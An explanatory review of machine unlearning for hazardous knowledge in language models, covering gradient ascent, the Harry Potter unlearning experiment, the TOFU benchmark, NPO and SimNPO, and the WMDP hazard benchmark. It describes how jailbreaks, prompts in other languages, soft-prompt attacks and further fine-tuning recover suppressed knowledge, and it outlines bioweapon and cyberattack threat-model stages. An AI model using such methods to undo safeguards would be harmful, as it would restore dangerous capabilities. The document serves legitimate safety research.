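# The adoption of machine unlearning for hazardous knowledge in language models

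## What unlearning is and what adopting it would mean

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned some chosen data or knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers first worked on it for privacy, so that companies could honour requests to erase personal data. They later applied it to large language models and to hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

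### Why nobody can simply delete a fact

A language model is a function that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random. During training, the software feeds in a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training on trillions of tokens, the model completes "The capital of France is" correctly, but its weights contain no entry for Paris that an engineer could look up and erase.

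Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain why it is hard to remove a single training example's contribution to a model. Training is incremental, so an example seen early affects every later update, because each update starts from weights that all the earlier ones have shaped. Training is also random, both in the order of the batches and in which of many equally good solutions it reaches. And nobody has an efficient way to measure how much one example moved the weights of a large network, so its contribution can't be subtracted. A developer who had saved the weights from just before the example was used could go back to them, but would then have to redo all the training since.

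Some knowledge in a language model appears to be localized, so surveys are a little too strong when they describe it, as they often do, as "distributed and entangled" (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, 2026). *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts the work behind ROME, a method for editing single facts, which found that factual associations correspond to localized computations that an editor can change directly. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) reports similar evidence from tests on 100 real-world entities, in which switching off the MLP layers (the blocks of a transformer that process each token separately) weakened the model's knowledge of an entity more than switching off the attention layers did.

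An editor therefore has some idea which weights to change, but those weights also serve other facts, and it is unclear where one fact ends and another begins. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, notes that "Biden is the US president" appears in countless wordings across news articles, books and text messages, and asks whether forgetting Joe Biden also means forgetting the colour of his cat. Liu expects knowledge to be harder to unlearn the more other knowledge depends on it. Car accidents in Palo Alto should be fairly easy to unlearn, the president harder, and the daily sunrise close to impossible without damaging the model.

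### Retraining, and the attempts to avoid it

The sure way to get a model that never saw a document is to train a new one on data without it. The full training data D is divided into a forget set F, whose influence has to be removed, and a retain set R, on which the model should stay as good as before. Retraining discards the old model and runs the whole training procedure on R. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that the field calls this the "gold standard" and that its cost is often prohibitive for today's models. Finding F can also be a large job. Liu gives the example of finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens.

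Exact unlearning is a shortcut that ends in the same place as retraining. "The same place" needs some care, because two training runs on identical data produce different weights. The definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. In slightly simplified notation from Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a procedure is exact if, for every D and every F,

distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(R).

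Approximate unlearning relaxes the equals sign. One picks a measure of distance between the two distributions, and a tolerance τ that the distance must not exceed. A popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much any one record can affect a result. For every set S of possible models it requires

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

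and the same inequality with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. The distance may concern the weights or only the model's behaviour, but the retrained model is the yardstick either way.

The best-known exact method is faster than full retraining but can reduce accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into shards, train one small model per shard, and let the models vote on each answer. To delete a record, they retrain only the model whose shard held it, starting from an earlier saved copy of its weights. With 20 shards, the scheme handled 8 deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on images of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set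 of photographs, the scheme was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy (counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the top five) dropped by 19.45 points, although starting from an already trained network recovered most of that loss.

A language model gets much of its ability from training one network on everything, so splitting it into shards is unattractive. A developer also cannot apply the scheme to a model that was trained without it. Nearly all unlearning of language models is therefore what Liu calls empirical. The developer trains the finished model a little more in a way that ought to make it forget, then tests whether it did. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set worse, is the simplest example. These methods come with no proof that the result is within any given distance of a retrained model.

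### Suppression and removal

Without a proof, unlearning has to be judged by tests, and questioning a model cannot by itself show whether knowledge has been suppressed or removed. Suppressed knowledge stays in the weights but no longer shows in the answers, while removed knowledge is no longer in the weights. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. In their account, suppression blocks an output but leaves the influence behind it potentially recoverable, and a change to the weights does not by itself establish success.

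A model can fail every test question about a fact and still hold most of a measurable trace of it, even when nobody intended the forgetting. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained new facts into a model one after another and tested it on the older ones. When asked about an old fact, the model tended to answer with the newest one, and for some facts it gave no correct answers at all. Where training had consisted of repeating the same statement, the model still kept, for these facts, about 69% of the gain in the statement's log-probability (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it) that the original training had produced. Because the scale is logarithmic, the probability itself may have fallen much further. The forgetting was accidental and occurred mainly under this style of training (a more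 varied style produced only three such cases), so the figure does not carry over to deliberate unlearning.

Removing records from a model's training data has its own weakness, since the model may still produce something that resembles them. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's holiday photographs from Disney parks, and the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey.

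### From personal records to fields of knowledge

How much this matters depends on what someone wants a model to forget, and that has changed over time. Bogen and colleagues trace the technical idea to work on "decremental learning" more than two decades ago. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang with introducing the concept under its present name in a 2015 paper. The push for unlearning came later, from European privacy law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Machine learning researchers commonly read that right as also covering models trained on the data, but lawyers have not settled the point.

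Unlearning next looked like a possible remedy for copyright claims, after authors and newspapers sued AI companies for training on their work. In 2024, Liu had the impression that companies facing such claims relied instead on guardrails, such as content moderation and extra training against reciting texts. At about the same time, people began to consider unlearning for hazardous knowledge. The interim scientific report for the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul suggested that unlearning could help to remove capabilities useful for weapons and cyberattacks, a claim that Bogen and colleagues quote with evident doubt.

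A privacy request fits the formal definition well because it names particular records. Those records are F, and the model retrained on R is at least a well-defined target. A safety team has no such list, because it wants to remove a field of knowledge, or really an ability, and the field overlaps with ordinary science. Bogen and colleagues observe that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum, which few people would want a model to forget. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may rebuild a harmful ability by combining harmless pieces that it kept. They also warn that a model with no understanding of security flaws may be worse at avoiding them in the code it writes. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning and think controlling capabilities is much harder.

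Yoon and colleagues conclude that the second use should not be called machine unlearning. They would keep that term for deleting a precisely specified dataset and call the rest suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment. They argue that WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in models, measures the suppression of a capability, because it has neither a defined forget set nor a retrained model to compare with. They are right about the evidence, but their definition would exclude most of the work on hazards that researchers call unlearning, so the broader meaning is more useful for tracing what became of that work.

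The looser target also comes with less strict requirements. Liu distinguishes revoking access to data, where a law may require proof of deletion, from correcting a model, where a developer may accept a result that is safe enough. A safety team might not care that traces of the knowledge remained in the weights if suppression reliably stopped the people it was meant to stop. Its ability to stop them depends on what they have access to.

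### Served models and open weights

A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let users reach the model through a chat window or a programming interface. An adversary can then do little more than send prompts and read answers. Those prompts can still include jailbreaks, which are written to get round a model's restrictions, and strings of text with the same effect found by automated search. The adversary can also supply the missing knowledge. Bogen and colleagues point out that a user who pastes an unlearned text into the prompt gives the model everything it needs to reason about it. Xu and colleagues add that search tools and stored memories can reintroduce unlearned material in the same way.

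The developer of a served model has other defences, however. It can screen prompts before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, and it can update those filters at any time. Liu considers unlearning more expensive than content filters. A common product feature lets customers fine-tune a served model, that is, train it further on their own examples. Barez and colleagues count such models among those at risk of relearning, in which a little further training brings the lost knowledge back.

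Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. An adversary can then read the internal activations, alter or delete individual weights, and train the model on any text they like. Barez and colleagues cite work in which training on even a small amount of harmless, unrelated text revived hazardous knowledge. Shankar and colleagues treat partial knowledge of a model, such as its architecture or the unlearning method used on it, as the most relevant threat for open-source releases. That seems to understate the threat, since anyone with the weights has full access to the model. Filters offer no protection either, because they run in software around the model and the person running it can leave them out. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer cannot recall it.

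Unlearning would add the most protection to models with public weights, because their safeguards have to be inside the model itself. But these models also face the strongest attackers, and suppressing hazardous knowledge is least likely to be enough against them. The obvious alternative for open-weight models is pretraining data filtering, which removes hazardous text before training begins.

### Five stages of adoption

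"Adoption" can mean anything from a mention in a footnote to use in a shipped product. The table lists five stages of adoption, with the evidence that would establish each stage and the evidence that people could easily mistake for proof of it.

| Stage | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Researchers cite the method | References in papers by other groups | The inventors citing themselves |
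| 2. Researchers run it as a baseline | Scores for the method, from the researchers' own runs, beside those of a newer one | A line in a section on related work |
| 3. Maintainers build it into shared code | A working version in a framework that other groups use | The inventors' own code release |
| 4. A company tries it in its own research | A paper or technical report in which company staff apply it to the company's models | A company employee among the authors of a university paper |
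| 5. A developer applies it to a released model | A model card or technical report that names both the method and the released model | A research checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) that academics have posted online |

The first three stages are research uptake, the use of a method by other researchers. The fourth falls between research uptake and developer adoption, since a company may test a method and then drop it. Only the fifth is developer adoption in the full sense. A method need not pass through the stages in order. For example, a framework can include a method that hardly anyone has yet run as a baseline, and its inclusion may lead more people to run it.

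The evidence also gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. Citations, results and code are public, but a company can change a served model without telling anyone. Outsiders can't identify unlearning from the model's answers alone. A model that fails a question about a pathogen may have gone through unlearning, or its developer may have filtered the training data, trained it to refuse, or put a filter in front of it. Confirming the fifth stage therefore requires a statement by the developer, though the absence of one is only weak evidence that the developer did nothing. Open-weight models are somewhat easier to check, because outsiders can probe the weights for remaining knowledge.

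A statement would not answer every question either. Xu and colleagues list six things that evidence for unlearning should cover: how much the target's influence fell, whether unrelated knowledge survived, whether the model stayed useful, whether the effect resists attempts at recovery, whether it lasts through later updates, and whether the tests reached every part of the system. A model card that reports a lower score on a quiz about hazards provides evidence only on the first.

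## From gradient ascent to the TOFU benchmark, 2022 to 2024

Unlearning for language models began with gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the text a model should forget. Researchers had no common benchmark for whether this worked until TOFU came out in January 2024. Nearly all experiments from 2022 to 2024 used models with between 125 million and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), so their scores are weak evidence of what current methods can do. Researchers had moved on from those models by 2026 but were still using the methods and the benchmark.

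### Training in reverse

Ordinary training lowers a model's prediction error on a text, and gradient ascent raises it. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, believed they were the first to make a language model unlearn a specific passage. For a passage of T tokens they used the standard training loss,

L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | all earlier tokens)],

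where each p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Training normally adjusts the weights to make L smaller. Jang and colleagues kept the formula and adjusted the weights to make L larger.

The experiments used GPT-Neo, a family of open-weight models, and passages of 200 tokens that the models had largely memorised. Unlearning stopped once a model did no better on the passages than its average on text it had never seen. One check counted how many tokens the model guessed correctly, and another gave it the start of a passage and measured how much of the rest it reproduced.

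The largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, correctly predicted 93.4% of the tokens in 32 such passages before unlearning and 31.0% afterwards. Its average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. Unlearning hurt the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, much more. Its benchmark average fell from 43.4% to 39.9%, and its score on dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6.

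Unlearning 128 passages at once substantially damaged all three models, but unlearning them in four successive groups of 32 avoided nearly all of the damage. The damage also depended on the kind of text. Unlearning eight passages from a collection of company emails lowered the middle-sized model's benchmark accuracy by 0.4 points, while unlearning eight from patent documents lowered it by 4.5.

Even successful unlearning could leave a model producing odd text. Before unlearning, one model was given the first half of a publisher's list of office addresses and recited the rest in full. Afterwards, it reproduced only about 3% of the rest and drifted into nonsense, including "Level three: Awesome."

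### Why gradient ascent has no floor

In ordinary training, the loss cannot fall below zero because the probability p that the model gives a text cannot exceed 1. Gradient ascent lowers log p, which has no lower limit, so the model can always improve its score by making the text less likely. Log p is about −0.7 when p is one half, −4.6 when p is one in a hundred and −13.8 when p is one in a million.

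Gradient ascent also updates the model most strongly after it has forgotten the answer. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a simple classifier, where the update to the relevant weights is proportional to 1 − p, and p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. While the model is still sure of the answer, p is close to 1 and the update is small. Once the model has forgotten it, p is close to 0 and the update is nearly at full strength.

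The weights that gradient ascent changes also hold the model's grammar and other knowledge. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, forgetting improved briefly, then the model's usefulness dropped towards zero and it produced gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point at a steady rate.

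An obvious repair is to train on the retain set at the same time, and this variant goes by the name of gradient difference. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, credit it to a 2022 paper by Bo Liu, Qiang Liu and Peter Stone and write the loss as

L_diff = −L(forget set) + L(retain set).

For every forget example, the software also draws one retain example and trains on it in the ordinary way. This pulls the model back towards sensible text, but the combined loss still has no lower bound. Although the retain term can't go below zero, the forget term can fall without limit, so a large enough rise in error on the forget set always outweighs any damage to performance on the retain set.

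### Microsoft's Harry Potter experiment

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), two researchers at Microsoft, had already decided against gradient ascent for a different reason. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, they set out to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B, Meta's open-weight model. They point out that most tokens in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" mainly makes it worse at handling the phrase "my name is". And if the model is trained not to name Ron as Harry's best friend, it will probably name Hermione instead.

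Instead, they wanted the model to predict what a model that had never been trained on the books would predict. They had no such model, so they approximated its predictions in two ways.

First they had GPT-4 pick out expressions peculiar to the books and propose generic replacements. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". After the replacements, the original model's predictions on the text mostly had nothing to do with wizardry.

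Then they trained a second copy of the model further on the books, which made it even more inclined to continue any text in the manner of Harry Potter. A token whose score rose in this "reinforced" copy was probably specific to the books. They combined the two sources as

v_generic = v_baseline − α × max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline),

where each v is a list of scores for every possible next token, v_baseline comes from the original model reading the translated text, and α was 5. Finally they fine-tuned the original model on the real text of the books, with the highest-scoring generic token as the target at each position.

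The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the original training of Llama 2 7B. When asked who Harry Potter's two best friends were, the new model named a talking cat and a dragon. Eldan and Russinovich measured "familiarity" by giving the model 300 prompts about the books and scoring its completions for details that revealed knowledge of them. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Scores on general benchmarks dropped a little, with HellaSwag, a test of common sense, going from 0.577 to 0.557.

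The abstract claims that the method will "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". The tests could not support this claim, because they mainly measured the model's responses to a fixed set of prompts. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged this limitation. They reported some leaks (the model still listed Hogwarts when asked for fictional schools), warned that adversarial methods might uncover more, and posted the model online so that others could test it.

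Others found plenty of knowledge that unlearning had not removed. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) raised the first challenge in the same month. It introduced a statistic for judging whether a text was in a model's training data, and used it to pick out passages and questions where unlearning might have failed. The model answered some of these questions correctly, including which spell summons objects.

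Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) then tested the unlearned model more systematically in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Its familiarity score stayed low on their own prompts, but it answered questions about Harry Potter about as well as the original model. It also represented the knowledge internally about as well as before, and the unlearning had removed untargeted knowledge in related domains.

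Some of the other attacks needed little skill. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples in which asking questions in Russian recovered facts about Harry Potter after unlearning. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) used a more technical attack, which requires access to the weights and alters the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model. The unlearned model named Harry's best friends as Sarah and Tom until the attack led it to name Ron and Hermione. The subtitle of *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) describes removing Harry Potter from a language model as "harder than reported".

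These tests suggest that fine-tuning suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it. The fine-tuned model answered questions about the material and represented it internally about as well as the original model did. Fine-tuning had taught it to avoid continuing text in a Harry Potter style, and the familiarity score measured that avoidance.

Microsoft staff altered another company's model as a proof of concept and published the checkpoint for researchers to attack, so the release does not count as adoption by a developer. Researchers did take up the method, and *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) still used it as a test case alongside gradient ascent and newer methods.

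A harder problem was that nobody knew how the unlearned model should behave, because there was no Llama 2 trained on everything except Harry Potter to compare it with. Training one would have taken another 184,000 GPU-hours. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* instead used a different 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining had not included the series. Any difference between that model and the unlearned one could therefore have come from the books or from other differences between the two models.

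### Two hundred authors who never existed

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids this problem by having the model forget invented people. Maini and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictitious authors, each made up of 20 question-answer pairs, for a total of 4,000. One question is what genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction.

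In a first attempt, GPT-4 gave most of the fictitious authors birth dates in the 1970s, very often in August, and filled their book titles with "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". To make the authors more convincing, Maini and colleagues specified each one's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and seeded the titles with words from real books.

Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-1.5, on all 200 authors. Llama 2's score for overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.36 to 0.98. The unlearning method has to make the fine-tuned model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 of them). For comparison, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the original model on only the remaining authors, which they call the retain model. It is the retrained model of the formal definition, but producing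 it takes a tiny fraction of the usual compute because the facts enter the model during a short fine-tuning run and not during pretraining.

TOFU scores an unlearned model on two scales. The first, *model utility*, measures how well the model still knows what it should. It uses three sets of questions, about the retained invented authors, real authors and general world facts, and applies three measures to each set: the probability of the correct answer, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one, and a quantity based on the truth ratio, explained below. Utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so a single low score reduces it sharply. A model with eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 has an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

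The truth ratio compares wrong answers with right ones. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five false answers in the same style. The ratio is

R = (average probability of the five false answers) / (probability of the paraphrased correct answer),

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. If the model gives the false answers an adjusted probability of 0.1 on average and the true one 0.5, R is 0.2 and the model evidently knows the fact. A model with no idea should have an R somewhere near 1. The paraphrase is there because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording the model saw.

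*Forget quality* measures forgetting by testing whether the unlearned model's truth ratios on all the forget questions could come from the same distribution as the retain model's. It is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. By the usual convention, a value above 0.05 means there is no statistically significant difference between the two models' truth ratios.

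Maini and colleagues checked the measure on Llama 2 models whose history they knew, and the results show some of its quirks.

| Share of authors to forget | Forget questions | Forget quality of the model before unlearning | Forget quality of a model never trained on any of the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.0005 | 0.165 |
| 5% | 200 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.030 |
| 10% | 400 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.003 |

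The models in the third column all know the forgotten authors equally well, yet their scores differ by many orders of magnitude because a p-value depends on the amount of data. More questions make the same difference easier to detect. By the formula in the paper, the gap between the curves has to exceed about 0.30 to be significant with 40 questions, but only about 0.14 with 200. Forgetting two authors therefore looks easier than forgetting ten partly because the test is more lenient with fewer questions.

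In the last column, a model never trained on these authors still falls below 0.05 on the two larger sets, even though it has nothing to forget. Presumably it differs from the retain model because it never learned the style of TOFU's answers. Forget quality measures resemblance to the retain model, so lacking the knowledge is not enough to pass. Maini and colleagues also warn that a model that produces gibberish may pass because it rates true and false answers as equally unlikely, although a model with random weights failed in their checks. TOFU therefore always reports forget quality alongside utility.

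### What the first baselines scored

Maini and colleagues tested four methods on this benchmark: gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on the retain set, and training the model to reply with some version of "I don't know". None of them worked. When the forget set covered 1% of the authors, the Llama 2 models mostly kept their utility, but forget quality never rose above 0.01. On larger forget sets, some models reached a high forget quality, but by then they had become unusable. One answered a question about an author's career plans by repeating the word "running". Gibberish appeared after as few as two passes through the forget set, even with methods that also trained on retained data.

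The damage was greatest on knowledge closest to the target. When gradient difference removed 5% of the invented authors, performance fell sharply on the others, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world knowledge. Training on the retain set did help, and gradient difference beat plain gradient ascent. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) later still found a significant drop in utility with gradient difference on TOFU, but most of the drop went away when a different forget loss replaced the gradient ascent term. This supports the view that the ascent term caused the damage.

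### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed such a replacement in April 2024. They started from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way to train chat models on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself, the reference model. For any answer, let r be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. With r_w for the preferred answer and r_l for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

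−(1/β) log σ(β log r_w − β log r_l),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. Minimising this loss raises r_w and lowers r_l.

In unlearning there is a bad answer, the one to forget, but no good answer to set against it. Zhang and colleagues therefore delete the r_w term and treat every forget example as a rejected answer. The result is Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO. After rearranging, and with a factor of 2 in place of 1,

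L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + r^β).

As the forget text becomes less likely, r goes to zero and so does the loss. It can't go any lower, so NPO has the floor that gradient ascent lacks. Differentiating shows how it behaves on the way down. The gradient is the same as for gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight

W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start, the current model and the reference model are identical, so r = 1 and W = 1, and NPO's gradient is as large as that of gradient ascent. The weight shrinks as forgetting proceeds. The values for β = 1 are as follows.

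| Forget text has become | Change in gradient ascent loss | Gradient ascent weight | NPO loss | NPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no less likely | 0 | 1 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10 times less likely | −2.3 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 100 times less likely | −4.6 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 times less likely | −6.9 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

With a smaller β, the weight on the gradient falls more slowly as the text becomes less likely. At β = 0.1 the weight is still 0.77 when the text has become a hundred times less likely, and as β approaches zero NPO turns into gradient ascent. The choice of β matters a great deal for long answers, because their probability is a product over many tokens. If each token in a 50-token answer becomes half as likely, the whole answer becomes about 10¹⁵ times less likely. The weight is then almost zero with β = 1, but about 0.06 with β = 0.1. In their simplified setting, Zhang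 and colleagues prove that the distance from the original model weights grows only logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO, but linearly under gradient ascent.

The difference was large on TOFU. Zhang and colleagues ran each method on Llama 2 7B with five random seeds. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO scored above 0.05 on forget quality. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set did so while largely preserving utility. After some tuning of the balance between its two loss terms, this combination exceeded 0.05 even at 90%. It also gave fluent but false answers about the forgotten authors, roughly as a model never trained on them would, whereas gradient ascent produced gibberish.

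In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, some of the older methods passed at 1%, whereas the original TOFU paper by Maini and colleagues found that none did. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues tested these models after every update and reported each method's best result. Gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update and then collapsed. A developer could not use such a peak, because finding it requires the retain model, and anyone who has that model has no need to unlearn. NPO's scores levelled off instead of collapsing, which may matter more in practice than its higher peak.

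However, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared NPO with gradient ascent on TOFU and found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly. This is consistent with NPO's formula, which weakens the updates once the output has become unlikely enough, whether or not the knowledge behind it is still in the weights.

### SimNPO and the missing reference model

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), a group that included three of NPO's four inventors, raised a different objection in *Simplicity Prevails*. NPO measures progress by how far each text's probability has fallen from its starting value, but those starting values vary widely. A passage that the model barely remembered needs little further unlearning, but r = 1 for every passage at the outset, so NPO gives them all equal weight. It then keeps lowering the probability of the barely remembered passages while the well-memorised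 ones need more unlearning.

SimNPO, their variant, drops the reference model and looks only at how likely the text is now, averaged over its tokens. For an answer y with |y| tokens the loss is

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) log σ(−(β/|y|) log p(y) − γ),

where γ is a margin that users often set to 0. With β = 1 and γ = 0, an answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.95, and one whose tokens are at 0.1 gets 0.18, in both cases divided by the length of the answer. The effort goes to what the model still remembers from the first step onwards. Fan and colleagues report a better forget quality than NPO's when 5% of TOFU's authors have to go, with the clearest gains on strongly memorised answers.

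SimNPO drops the reference model, which had also helped keep the unlearned model close to the original. In tests for *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), models unlearned with SimNPO often diverged far from the original and lost much of their utility, even with a retain term in the loss. The name "SimNPO" also does not always refer to the same method. Fan and colleagues formulate unlearning as a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss, while *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as working without an explicit retain objective. A poor score for SimNPO in one paper may therefore be weak evidence about the version in another.

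### What TOFU made possible, and what it left out

Maini and colleagues published the TOFU dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, along with the Llama 2 model that had learned about all 200 authors, so that other groups could repeat the exercise. The project also had a public leaderboard and a code repository, which the shared framework OpenUnlearning later replaced. Jang and colleagues had released code in 2022, and the inventors of NPO and SimNPO also released theirs, but TOFU's common starting model and score let researchers compare results from different groups.

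Other groups quickly adopted TOFU. By June 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% task, starting from the released model, so the easiest level was close to its maximum within five months of the benchmark's release. In late 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) called TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. Papers also continued to cover NPO, including *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026).

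Invented facts make unlearning easier to measure accurately because the experimenter controls their source. No web page mentions Carmen Montenegro, so the model can only have learned about her from the fine-tuning data. The forget set therefore contains all the training data on the facts to be forgotten, and training the comparison model takes five passes over a few thousand questions.

TOFU has an exact forget set, but hazardous knowledge does not, because a model picks it up during pretraining. TOFU's fictional authors are also largely independent of one another, so a model that has forgotten one of them can't work out her birthplace from what it knows about the rest. Hazardous knowledge is more closely tied to the ordinary science around it. Eldan and Russinovich raised a similar concern in 2023, when they doubted that their method would work on textbooks, which have fewer distinctive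 names to replace and focus more on ideas.

Maini and colleagues designed TOFU with a private person in mind who appears in a single article and wants a model to forget it. They did not design it for hazards, and they deliberately left out the unlearning of harmful behaviour. TOFU's metrics use the probabilities of prepared answers and involve no attempt to recover the knowledge, so a model that had merely suppressed what it knew about an author could still score highly.

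The two purposes also call for different behaviour. Zhang and colleagues concede that a model that answers "I don't know" too often may be tolerable if the only aim is to prevent undesirable output. TOFU gives such a model a lower score because it does not resemble the retain model, but a developer worried about weapons might accept it if it refused only questions on the dangerous subject and kept refusing them under attack.

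## WMDP and RMU, a hazard benchmark released together with a method, March 2024

In March 2024, researchers moved from making models forget invented authors to making them forget weapons-related knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also released an unlearning method meant to make a model fail the biology and cybersecurity questions while staying good at everything else. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe both in *The WMDP Benchmark* and argue that a lack of public tests was holding back research on unlearning hazardous knowledge, because AI companies kept their evaluations private and limited them to a few specific routes to an attack.

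The first release of the WMDP benchmark, in March 2024, had 4,157 questions and came with a method called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). In late April, the team reduced the benchmark to 3,668 questions and replaced CUT with a simpler method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). The peer-reviewed version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), in the proceedings of the machine learning conference ICML, uses the smaller question set and RMU.

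### From threat models to questions

Academics and technical consultants in each field began with a threat model, which describes the steps an attacker would take and the points where a language model could help. They then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know at those points.

In the threat model for biology, an attacker chooses an agent, designs it, builds it, tests it, learns from the results and finally releases it. Li and colleagues focused on agents that spread from person to person, because they expected advances in synthetic biology to increase that risk the most. They deliberately covered some steps thinly. For instance, the only questions that touch on release are about historical weapons programmes.

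For cybersecurity, the four stages are reconnaissance, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, delivering the attack, and keeping control of the machine afterwards. Of the original 2,225 questions, 1,455 concern the second stage, which Li and colleagues describe as often the hardest part of an attack, and only 21 concern reconnaissance. Many of the questions require the model to interpret source code, assembly code or network packets, so they test skill as well as recall.

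The chemistry questions cover buying materials, synthesis, purification, transport and use. Nearly a third of them (130 of 412) fall under general knowledge of the substances.

| Field | Questions in March 2024 | Questions after the April revision |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 |

According to the notes in the Center for AI Safety's code repository for *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), some cybersecurity questions were cut because they were too long to run easily in batches, and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse. The notes credit people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI with identifying the problem with the biology questions, about one in six of which was removed. Staff at both companies had therefore looked closely at the benchmark within seven weeks of its release,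 although this is not evidence that either company tried unlearning.

### Asking about the neighbourhood of a hazard

A public list of questions and answers on how to build a weapon would help someone build one. Li and colleagues therefore divided knowledge into general science that a model should keep, directly dangerous knowledge, and knowledge that falls between the two. WMDP tests only the middle category. One sample question is about which mutation often arises in poliovirus as it adapts to growing in cell culture.

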